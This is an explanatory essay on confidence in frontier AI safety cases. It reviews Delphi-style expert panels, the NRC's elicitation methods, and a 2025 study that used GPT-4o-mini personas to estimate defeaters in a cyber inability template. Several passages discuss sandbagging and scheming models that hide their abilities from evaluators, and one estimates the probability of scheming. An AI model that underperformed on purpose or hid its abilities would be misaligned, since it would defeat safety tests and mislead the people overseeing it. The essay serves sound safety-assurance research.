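# Expert panels and language-model panels for setting confidence in frontier AI safety cases

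## Safety cases, confidence and structured expert panels

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, cars, petrochemical works and healthcare systems. The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt them formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety cases are newer to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models.

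Every safety case ends in a claim, and whoever approves a deployment needs to know how far to trust it. Confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, expressed as a probability. Nobody can look up this probability for a new AI model, so since 2025 several research groups have tried to estimate it, or the risks that feed into it, by questioning experts in structured rounds. Some have used language models in place of the experts. The methods come from nuclear engineering and Cold War defence research, and critics raised some of the current doubts about them not long after they were developed.

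### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

In November 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute three months later, published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which developers could fill in for their own models. The template addresses cyberattacks with an inability argument, which holds that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same type of argument in its sketch of a safety case. Developers were already relying on such arguments without writing them down. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, anyone who points to a low score on a capability test as proof of safety is making an inability argument.

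Goemans and colleagues split the top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into two sub-claims. The first is that the system would give attackers no uplift in conventional attacks, meaning that access to the model would not increase their chance of success. The second covers new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for these in advance, so this sub-claim rests on monitoring after release and on the developer's readiness to take the model offline.

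In the branch on conventional attacks, the developer starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The worked example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest risk models strictly need testing, on the reasoning that a system too weak for those will be too weak for the rest. The developer then picks proxy tasks for the real attack. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The AI system attempts the tasks, and the developer compares its score with the scores of people of known skill.

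This produces a leaf claim, which evidence supports directly and which has no further claims beneath it. One example from the template is that the system scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on the vulnerability discovery tasks. The evidence is the test result and an independent review of how the testers got it.

Most of the weak points are in the inferences from one level to the next. A model's failure at capture-the-flag exercises is evidence that the model is safe only if those exercises resemble real attacks. The developer must state this condition in the template as a side-claim, which explains why the lower claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim above. Some side-claims are supported by experiments or expert opinion, but others are only assumed. For instance, Goemans and colleagues assume without support that they have identified every important way in which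 testers might fail to draw out the model's full ability.

A specific doubt that would undermine part of the argument, if it held, is a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a paper from the AI Governance Taskforce of the organisation Arcadia Impact, sort defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself. Suppose the developer claims that it can take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. Evidence that staff would ignore the emergency protocol under pressure counts directly against that.
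- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. If a model can deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, a low score no longer shows low ability.

All of this leaves the decision-maker with a yes or a no. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, as if a supported claim were 100% true, and suggest that later work assign a probability to each claim and carry the probabilities up through the structure. The problem gets worse as models improve. The AI Security Institute expects confidence in an inability argument to fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, because doubts about whether the tests measure the right thing or the threshold is in the right place start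 to matter.

### The probability in the claim and the probability of the claim

That confidence figure is easily confused with the probability inside the risk claim itself. Risk combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, so a claim about risk always includes a probability, stated or implied. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a billion dollars of damage is at most 1%, which is a statement about the world. The developer's confidence in the argument for that claim might be only 70%, because the tests were thin or the list of risk models was incomplete.

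The Arcadia Impact paper uses the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty, the forecaster can report 95% confidence in the forecast. This figure is a property of the forecasting process. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. A very strong claim ("no cyber risk at all") will have low confidence, while a weaker one that states an explicit limit on the probability of harm can have more.

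How the two should combine is a fair question, and for one simple case there is an exact answer. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, wrote about software that has to work when called on, such as the software that shuts down a reactor. They separated uncertainty about the system's behaviour from uncertainty in the assessment of it, and complained that engineers had long neglected the latter. Suppose an expert believes, with confidence 1 − *x*, that the probability of failure on demand is below *y*, and will commit to nothing more. The worst case consistent with that belief puts all the confidence exactly at *y* and all the doubt on certain failure. The chance that the system fails the next time someone needs it is then at most

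(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

An expert's doubt about a claim adds to the risk almost one for one. If the requirement is a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and the expert argues for 1 in 10,000 to leave a margin, the doubt *x* can be no larger than about 0.0009, so the expert must be 99.91% confident in the stronger figure. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that failure is certain if the claim is wrong. A less pessimistic bound needs a further argument about how bad things could be in that case.

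### Where the confidence figure could come from

A weather forecaster can derive a figure of 95% from a long record of forecasts and outcomes, but a frontier AI safety case has no such record. It concerns one system in one setting, and the developer may well replace that system before anyone learns whether the case was sound. Nobody has yet observed the harms that matter most. Even an actual attack would settle little, because a single success or failure is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

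Testing can supply frequencies for some leaf claims, such as how often a model solves a given exercise, but not for the side-claim that the exercise resembles a real attack on a power grid by a motivated criminal. That claim takes judgment. In practice, either one author of the safety case makes the judgment in private, or several people make it under rules.

Many safety engineers also distrust the second option, at least when it produces a number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. One viewed quantitative methods positively, 13 viewed them negatively, and the other five had no opinion or an unclear one.

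### A Delphi round, step by step

The best-known set of rules for structured expert panels is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, developed in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

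1. A facilitator sends every panellist the same question and the same briefing material.
2. Each panellist answers alone, with a number and written reasons. Take a made-up question, the chance that an unskilled attacker with access to a certain model completes one step of an attack. Five panellists answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%.
3. The facilitator removes the names and summarises. The median is 10% and the middle half of the answers runs from 5% to 20%. The summary also sets out the main arguments for higher and lower figures.
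4. The panellists read the summary. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, those outside the middle half have to defend their answers or reconsider them. Here that means the panellists at 2% and 60%.
5. Everyone answers again, still alone. The new answers open the next round, and the facilitator stops when they settle down or after an agreed number of rounds.

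Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or loud panellist from dominating the group. The written reasons give the panellist at 60% a chance to persuade the others, if that panellist knows something they don't. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. This time and expense are much of the reason for trying language models as panellists.

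The early RAND exercise that made the method known asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final answers from 167 to 360. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest at the end. No one ever found out whether the true figure lay in the final range.

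Delphi studies usually produce this kind of shrinkage. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most cases a wide first-round spread narrows with every later round. This narrowing does not necessarily mean that the group is moving towards the truth, and the method had a harsh critic inside RAND itself. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, measured it against the standards of social science experiments and concluded that conventional Delphi was "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique", with possible value only as an informal aid to thinking.

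### Panels that keep their disagreements

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants. Reactor cores rarely melt, so the NRC had little or no experience to draw on for many important quantities and needed estimates from experts. These quantities included the probability that hydrogen burns before the reactor vessel fails and the pressure at which the containment building fails. The NRC had been criticized for its first such study, in 1975, and for an early draft of this one. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the new, formal procedure for using expert judgment as a response to both sets of criticism.

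The NRC set up seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and the commission and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on almanac questions whose answers the trainers knew. The experts then had one to four months to work on the problems and run their own calculations. At a final meeting they explained their methods to one another but did not share their numbers, because people in a group tend to conform without noticing. Interviewers then questioned the experts, almost always one at a time, and turned each one's views into a probability distribution. The staff averaged the distributions with equal weights and fed the results into a computer model of the whole accident.

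Averaging the experts' distributions, without seeking consensus, preserved the width of their disagreement in the final risk figures. The commission also stated that distributions built from subjective inputs are themselves subjective. Its staff still work in this tradition. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) recommends expert panels where data are sparse or don't apply, or where a problem is too complex to model accurately. It gives their aim as representing the "center, body, and range" of what the technical community thinks.

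The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a Delphi-style method that grew out of work by Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues on expert judgment in ecology and biosecurity. In the first of two rounds, panellists look into the question and answer privately, usually with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers without names and, unlike in a classic Delphi, talk to one another directly, led by a facilitator. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that only some panellists had and to reveal where they have read the question differently. Each panellist then answers privately again, with no obligation to change their estimates, and the facilitator combines the final answers mathematically.

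### Agreement and accuracy

The spread of a panel's estimates is how far they lie from one another, which anyone can measure as soon as the panel finishes. Calibration is how closely the panel's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated panel rates at 90% turn out to be true. Measuring calibration requires a set of questions with known answers.

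Experts can agree closely and still be overconfident, as an invented example shows. Panel A has five experts who assess 20 claims. Their answers on every claim fall between 88% and 92% and average 90%. Later, 12 of the claims (60%) turn out to be true, so the panel is 30 points too confident. Panel B assesses the same claims. Its members' answers range from 40% to 80% on each claim and average 60%, which matches the share of claims that were true.

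The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Panel A scores 0.33 and panel B scores 0.24. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than panel A, the panel whose members agreed.

Experts can end up like panel A because they've read the same reports, trained in the same places and acquired the same blind spots. Rounds of feedback narrow the spread of their answers further whether or not anyone has learned anything, so a narrow spread in the final round of a Delphi study is weak evidence of accuracy. The first-round spread is more informative because the panellists haven't yet seen one another's answers.

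Panel B is calibrated, but it gave 60% to true and false claims alike, so its answers are of little use for telling them apart. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, designed what he called the classical model to reward experts for being both calibrated and informative, and published it in book form in 1991. Experts answer seed questions from their own field, and the facilitator knows the answers but they don't. For each question, the experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true value should fall below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle bands and one above the highest.

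Suppose instead that five of the true answers fall in each of an expert's four bands. The expert's 90% ranges then contained the truth only half the time. Cooke's calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's stated percentages were accurate, which here is roughly 0.0001. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight on the real questions is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

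The NRC instead weighted every expert equally, on the grounds that many studies had found this simple method to perform best. Cooke's approach also needs seed questions that resemble the real ones. A geologist can find those in past measurements, but good seed questions are scarce for estimating how much a new AI model helps an attacker, and skill at answering the existing ones may not carry over to that estimate.

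### Twelve experts judge a safety system

Experiments in which a panel states its confidence in a safety claim are rare, but Bloomfield and colleagues ran one for their 2007 paper. They recruited 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems, and asked for their judgments about the failure probability of a safety function in four phases. The experts gave their first judgment after a 20-minute presentation of the system and their second after each had privately asked for more information. They gave the third after everyone had seen all the information that anyone had asked for, and the fourth after a Delphi phase in which they could discuss their decisions.

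The scale was the safety integrity level (SIL), an engineering standard that sorts systems by how often they fail when called on. SIL 2 means a failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the probabilities for SIL 1 are ten times higher. Three of the 12 panelists were doubters, who gave the system a very high failure rate. The paper reports that "the group" was about 90% confident that the system met SIL 2 or better. It doesn't make clear whether that figure includes the doubters, which matters because they were a quarter of the panel. The system's true failure rate wasn't known, so the experiment can't show who was right.

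It does show that people can be 90% confident in SIL 2 and still arrive at an average failure probability of 0.01, right on the border with SIL 1, as the group's judgments did. A failure probability can't be below zero but can be much higher than expected, so a little doubt raises the average. For example, if someone puts 90% of their belief on 0.003, well inside SIL 2, and 10% on 0.073, the average is already 0.01.

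Safety assessors had been allowing for this by rule of thumb, treating a system that looked like SIL 2 as SIL 1. In the safety justification for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about the software development process led to a tenfold reduction in the reliability claimed for the software. Bloomfield and colleagues thought even a tenfold reduction might be too small where a case rests mainly on expert judgment and on having followed the right process, and suggested lowering such claims by two levels, a factor of a hundred.

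## The 2025 proposal to let language models estimate doubts about a safety case

Getting 12 specialists to judge a single claim takes a lot of work, and a safety case contains many claims. In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried a less laborious substitute, a Delphi panel in which a language model played every expert. They wanted to attach probabilities to the cyber inability template using Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed for building and checking safety cases. Assurance 2.0 requires a probability for each leaf claim, given its evidence, but practitioners must find these numbers themselves.

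Some claims in a safety case are easy to assign a probability. If the claim is that a model scored below a certain level in a test, and the evidence is the checked result of that test, the probability can be 1. Other claims are forecasts about people. One example in the Arcadia Impact paper is that the developer will take its system offline within a day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. Estimating the probability of this means guessing whether executives would follow their emergency protocol when it costs them a great deal of money. A regulator has little reason to trust the developer's own guess if nobody outside the company can inspect the reasoning or repeat the process and get the same answer.

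A panel of language models seemed to offer a way around this. Anyone with the code can read the prompts, rerun the panel and change one setting at a time. Barrett and colleagues say they also chose it because they lacked the access and time to recruit human experts. They knew of no earlier attempt at such a panel, so they tested it on ordinary forecasting questions before using it on safety questions.

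### Fifty copies of one model

A simulated expert is a language model prompted to answer as a panellist with a given professional background, called its persona. The panel had 50 of them, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. They shared 40 personas, among them a technology futurist, a macroeconomist and an analyst of regulatory policy, so ten personas appeared twice. For each question the procedure went as follows:

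1. Each simulated expert receives a description of the scenario and gives a probability between 0% and 100%.
2. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, it counts this as consensus and stops.
3. Otherwise it adds a summary of the round, including the individual answers, to the next prompt, and the experts answer again. There are at most five rounds.
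4. The program takes a weighted mean. Each expert's weight is the inverse of the standard deviation of its own answers across the rounds, so those that moved least count most.

Fifty copies of one model would normally give much the same answer, even with different personas. Barrett and colleagues therefore raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable next word. The answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2. They chose 1.5 and found qualitatively similar results between 1 and 1.75. They justified the high setting by citing RAND guidance that a good Delphi study should seek diverse perspectives.

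Randomness is probably not the kind of diversity RAND had in mind. Human panellists often disagree because they know different things or have read the question differently, but the disagreement in this panel comes partly from how much randomness the operator sets. Barrett and colleagues count this control over variability as an advantage. But it also means that the spread of the 50 answers doesn't measure how uncertain the relevant professions are.

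### A test on 100 resolved questions

Barrett and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Users had posted the questions after 1 December 2023, and all had since resolved. The model's training data end in October 2023, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The benchmark was the average Metaculus forecast just before each question closed.

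The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those from Metaculus and, by the team's measure, better calibrated. Barrett and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair to the panel. The human forecasters could follow the news until the question closed, which sometimes gave them more than six months of information that the model lacked. They also had an interest in forecasting or experience of it.

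It is surprising that a small model with stale information beat a well-informed crowd, so the result needs a closer look. The calibration score appears only in a chart, and the paper doesn't define it. The team may have used the Brier score, because *Delphi Pipeline*, dvlan26's description of what appears to be a copy of the code, gives Brier scores as its example of a calibration metric. If it did, the result covers overall accuracy as well as calibration, which makes it more surprising.

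Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better score to its less extreme probabilities, but these help only if the crowd is overconfident. Suppose the crowd gives each event in a group a 95% probability and the panel gives each 70%. If 95% of the events happen, the crowd's Brier score is about 0.05 and the panel's is 0.11, where lower is better. The panel scores better only if fewer than 82.5% of the events happen. The same threshold applies to a plain comparison of stated and actual frequencies, because it is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Either the crowd was badly overconfident on these 100 questions or something in the scoring favoured the panel. The team limit their claim to the questions they selected, which seems right.

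Independent evidence about the model comes from *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024 and gave each model summaries of recent news. GPT-4o-mini came last, with a Brier score of about 0.27, a little worse than answering 50% every time. On science and technology, the closest category to AI safety, it scored 0.33. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 0.135 on the full set.

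These results don't strictly contradict each other. The questions were different. Lu also averaged only five answers, while the panel had 50 and several rounds of feedback, which may have pulled overconfident answers towards the middle. That could improve calibration without helping the panel tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The panel was also more likely to be wrong on questions where the simulated experts disagreed more. If it held up, this result would matter more than the previous one, because disagreement could then serve as a warning of the panel's errors. The p-value was 0.053, meaning that if disagreement and error were unrelated, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in 19. Barrett and colleagues call the link "a strong tendency", though the result narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They suggest that when the model has few reliable patterns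 to draw on, its copies use different fragments of what it learned, so their answers vary more. That's plausible, but a single borderline result on 100 questions isn't enough to rely on.

The team also looked at the questions on which the panel differed most from Metaculus. Many concerned political or organisational developments that depended on shifting alliances, strategic decisions and fast-changing information. Whether a company would switch off its own product under pressure is a question of this kind, and it was one of the reasons the team had wanted a panel.

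Much of this could improve with a better model. GPT-4o-mini is old and was never a strong forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of 11 analyses, finds that forecasting bots are nearly as accurate as the Metaculus community, though still less accurate than professional forecasters. edflahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that one system has matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The weakness of the 2025 panel is therefore little evidence of what a similar panel could do with a current model on dated questions that someone later resolves, though the doubts in a safety case are a different sort of question.

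### Estimates for eight defeaters

After the test, Barrett and colleagues asked the panel for the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues would be "sustained", meaning that an investigation would confirm the doubt. They ran the whole procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs (points) |
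|---|---|---|
| Harm from new kinds of attack may come too fast for those monitoring to respond | 71% | 6 |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Serious attack methods may stay secret, for instance for national security reasons | 69% | 5 |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on | 66% | 4 |
| Combined test scores may miss real-world abilities | 68% | 5 |
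| Evaluators can't see every improvement that others make to similar models | 62% | 7 |
| Attackers may have better data for fine-tuning (further training) than evaluators do | 73% | 4 |
| A scheming model, one that hides its abilities on purpose, gets past fine-tuning meant to reveal them | 19% | 5 |

Seven of the eight figures fall between 62% and 73%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that all the defeaters except scheming are highly likely. They expect a developer to remove or reduce most of them with further work on the safety case, so the figures apply to an unfinished template.

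It isn't clear what would make any of these numbers right or wrong. A Metaculus question has a closing date and written rules for deciding the answer. Goemans and colleagues wrote their defeaters as general warnings about things that "could" or "might" happen, with no date, named developer or test that would settle them. Some are close to certain if read literally, since some serious attack methods obviously stay secret and companies obviously have incentives to keep selling their products. The defeaters could also be read as predictions that the doubt would defeat a particular safety case, but the answer would then depend on the system, the developer and the evidence, which a template doesn't specify. A figure of about 67% might be a compromise between the two readings. Good performance on Metaculus wouldn't show that the panel can answer such questions, because nobody could score the answers.

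Barrett and colleagues suggest that in a real safety case, the prompt could include the evidence behind a claim, and the model could look up documents or use other tools. This would give the panel something specific to judge. But the developer would still have to rewrite "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns" as a question with an answer, such as whether this company, if told that its model had enabled a new type of attack, would have withdrawn it by the end of the next day.

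A general tendency to answer yes may also explain why the estimates are similar. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions. The average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the questions resolved as yes. The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever they are asked. GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the 12 models, and 31 questions is a small sample. Still, in all eight defeaters "yes" means that the doubt holds, so a tendency to answer yes would raise every estimate. A simple check would be to ask the opposite question as well, such as whether monitoring will keep pace with new attacks, and see if the two answers add up to 100%, but Barrett and colleagues don't report doing this.

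The 19% for scheming shows that the panel could give a low answer. Goemans and colleagues had themselves written in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be able to underperform deliberately. The panel may have been repeating a view common in its training data. That would have been reasonable at the time, but the view would need updating with each new generation of models.

### Stable answers and stubborn panellists

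Barrett and colleagues take the low standard deviations as a sign that the pipeline gives consistent estimates, which they see as an advantage over human assessors, whose judgments of the same evidence can vary widely. But running the same model ten times on the same prompts only measures how much chance affects the result. If the model misreads the question, lacks a relevant fact or leans towards yes, it will do so in all ten runs, and the standard deviation will be just as low.

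The variation between runs is also fairly large for a panel of 50. If 50 independent answers have a standard deviation of 10 points and all count equally, their mean should vary by only about 1.4 points from run to run (10 divided by the square root of 50). For the mean to vary by 5 points, the individual answers would need a standard deviation of about 35. The 50 simulated experts probably aren't 50 independent opinions. Perhaps the feedback moves the members of each panel in the same direction, or the weighting lets a few members dominate. The borderline link between disagreement and error concerned the spread of answers among panellists, so it isn't evidence that agreement between whole runs indicates accuracy.

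Barrett and colleagues allowed for more uncertainty on the Metaculus questions elsewhere in the paper. They treated each estimate as though it rested on ten observations and drew 95% credible intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true probability with 95% confidence. For an estimate of 70%, this gives a range from roughly 40% to 90%. The figure of ten is an assumption, so the width of the range isn't evidence of how uncertain the estimate is. But a range that wide seems closer to a sensible level of doubt about the defeaters than "plus or minus 5".

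Later experiments also cast doubt on whether copies of one model benefit from seeing each other's answers. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, their error fell by about 4%. When they were copies of the same model, it rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, likewise found that mixed groups benefited from deliberating and groups of copies didn't. A persona can't add anything the model never learned, but it can change which of the model's ideas come up first. Schneider and Schramm gave their models standard instructions, so their result doesn't show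 whether 40 different personas would have helped.

Barrett and colleagues say their weighting rule gives more influence to "stable and credible contributions", but it only measures stability. Suppose two panellists answer a question over three rounds. One gives 68%, 69% and 70%. The other starts at 70%, finds a persuasive argument in the feedback and moves to 50% and then 30%. The standard deviations are 1 and 20, so the first panellist gets 20 times the weight of the second. The final estimate is 68%, whereas a simple average of the last answers would be 50%, so the argument has little effect on the result even if it is sound.

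Giving more weight to panellists whose answers move less between rounds is odd in a Delphi study, which has several rounds so that panellists can change their minds. A human expert who holds firm might have good reasons. But with a language model at temperature 1.5, some of the movement between rounds is random, so some of the most heavily weighted panellists will have given similar answers by chance. The rule would also give infinite weight to a panellist that never moves, because its standard deviation is zero, and it can't be applied if the panel agrees in the first round, because there are no later answers to compare. The paper doesn't explain how the code dealt with either case.

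Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, was an obvious alternative, and the 100 Metaculus questions could have been used for this. It might not have helped much here, because one model was behind all 40 personas and any differences in their accuracy could easily have been luck. It would make more sense in a panel of different models, or of models and people.

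### Deciding which doubt to tackle first

Goemans and colleagues asked for research on the relative importance of defeaters, so that developers could see where a safety case was weakest. In response, Barrett and colleagues propose a procedure that uses the panel's estimates to rank defeaters.

A safety team first deals with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, then with those that would force the widest changes to the system or the safety case if they were sustained. It scores the rest with a formula:

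score = (*w*ₚ × probability + *w*ᵢ × impact) / (*w*ₑ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is sustained. Impact is how much confidence in the higher claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is the team's own judgment, from 0 to 1, of how hard the doubt would be to resolve. The *w*s are weights the team chooses in advance. Doubts with higher scores come first.

Barrett and colleagues work through an example with invented inputs and every weight set to 1. One doubt is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past. It has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, for a score of 1.38. The other doubt, that decision-makers under pressure would ignore the shutdown protocol, has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, for a score of 0.85. The team should therefore look into the undetected attacks first.

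The panel's estimates for the two closest defeaters were 71% and 67%. Using these in place of the invented probabilities gives scores of 1.32 and 0.88, in the same order as before. The panel's numbers would rarely change the order of the seven similar defeaters, because the highest estimate, 73%, is only 18% above the lowest, while the difference in effort between 0.6 and 0.8 changes a score by a third. The ranking would mostly follow the safety team's guesses about workload, which are the sort of private judgment the panel was meant to replace.

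The estimates would affect where scheming ranks, and would probably put it too low. If scheming had the same impact and effort as the undetected attacks, a 19% chance would give it a score of 0.45, far down the list, even though a model that could hide its abilities would undermine every reassuring test result in the safety case. However, a team could reasonably decide in the earlier steps that scheming would force wide changes, and deal with it before any scoring. The estimate then wouldn't affect the order.

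Another problem is that the formula adds probability and impact. A doubt with a probability of 0.75, an effort of 0.6 and no impact would still score 1.25 and rank above the shutdown doubt. The two terms also serve different aims. Investigating the most likely doubts first is a good way to find a fatal flaw early. But the team gains confidence only if it refutes a doubt, and it is less likely to refute the doubts that are most likely to be sustained.

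Barrett and colleagues note that the impact values in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise teams to test how much the choice of weights changes the ranking. They also acknowledge that the method treats doubts as independent. The defeaters in the template may well be related. For example, commercial pressure could lead a company both to choose easy tests and to resist a shutdown, so evidence of one should raise the estimate for the other.

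### Panels of people and models

For now, Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to make the estimates, either alone or with help from language models, and don't suggest that developers rely only on simulated experts. In the mixed version, the human panellists receive the models' forecasts and reasons and correct them using current data and knowledge of the field. The team hope this would make panels converge faster, reduce blind spots and improve calibration, but they didn't test it.

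Faster convergence may mean that the panel loses some of the independent knowledge its human experts were there to supply, because experts who see a confident estimate from a model before forming their own view may stay close to it. Delphi studies already guard against this by collecting each expert's first answer privately. A mixed panel could do the same by showing the models' estimates only after the human experts have given theirs.

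It might be better still to average human and model forecasts that were made separately. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did significantly better for both models, with scores of 0.13 and 0.14. People shown a model's forecast might revise better than these models did, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Even so, a mixed panel that discusses and revises its forecasts should have to beat that average before anyone uses it in a safety case.

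## How small doubts add up across a safety case

Assurance 2.0 has two rules for turning a panel's probabilities for the leaf claims into a probability for the top claim. Both need only simple arithmetic, and they make it possible to work out how accurate a panel would have to be.

### Logic before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat the argument in a safety case as an informal proof. At every step, the sub-claims and the side-claim together must guarantee the claim above them, not just make it likely. Reviewers check this by reading the argument, and they also search for defeaters. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it attacks and every claim above that one count as unsupported. Assessors put probabilities on the claims only after the whole argument has passed.

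The separation is meant to avoid a problem that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found in 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence. They altered the inventors' examples and got implausible results from every method. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes one such case. When confidence that a list of hazards was complete was cut from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject an argument with such a weak side-claim before anyone calculated confidence in it.

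The simulated panel's estimates for the eight defeaters therefore can't go into the calculation as they stand, because the developer has to resolve each defeater first. If they were used anyway, the case would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of holding up, assuming that the eight doubts are independent and that any one of them, if sustained, would defeat the case.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

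Take a claim that rests on several components, meaning its sub-claims and its side-claim. Since the components together guarantee the claim, Bloomfield and Rushby take confidence in the claim to be the probability that all of them are true. For two components A and B, that probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

If A and B are independent, the last term is simply P(B), and the confidence is the product of the two probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also justify the product without independence. They argue that in a sound case, people judge each component on the assumption that the rest of the case holds, so the number they give for B is already the probability of B given A. With *n* components the product rule is

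confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The other rule works with doubts, where the doubt in a component is 1 − *p*. If the claim is false, at least one component must be false. The chance of at least one failure can't be greater than the separate chances added together, so

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero.

This sum-of-doubts bound holds however the components depend on one another. It is exact only when no two components could be false at once. Otherwise the sum counts some situations more than once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. Independent claims can be false together, so the sum still double-counts. For example, two independent claims at 90% are both true with probability 81%, but the bound gives 80% because it counts twice the 1% chance that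 both are false. The mistake makes little difference to their results, but it could lead a reader to discard the bound for a safety case whose claims are related, where the bound is most useful.

Confidence can also be higher than the product of the individual probabilities when claims are related. If one understaffed team would be the cause of every failure, the failures tend to happen together, and the chance that everything works may be as high as the chance that the weakest component works. Bloomfield and Rushby originally expected reasonable estimates to lie between the results of their two rules, but here the true figure could be higher than both.

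### A seven-day shutdown

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to one fragment of the cyber safety case, the claim that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. They invented the probabilities for illustration.

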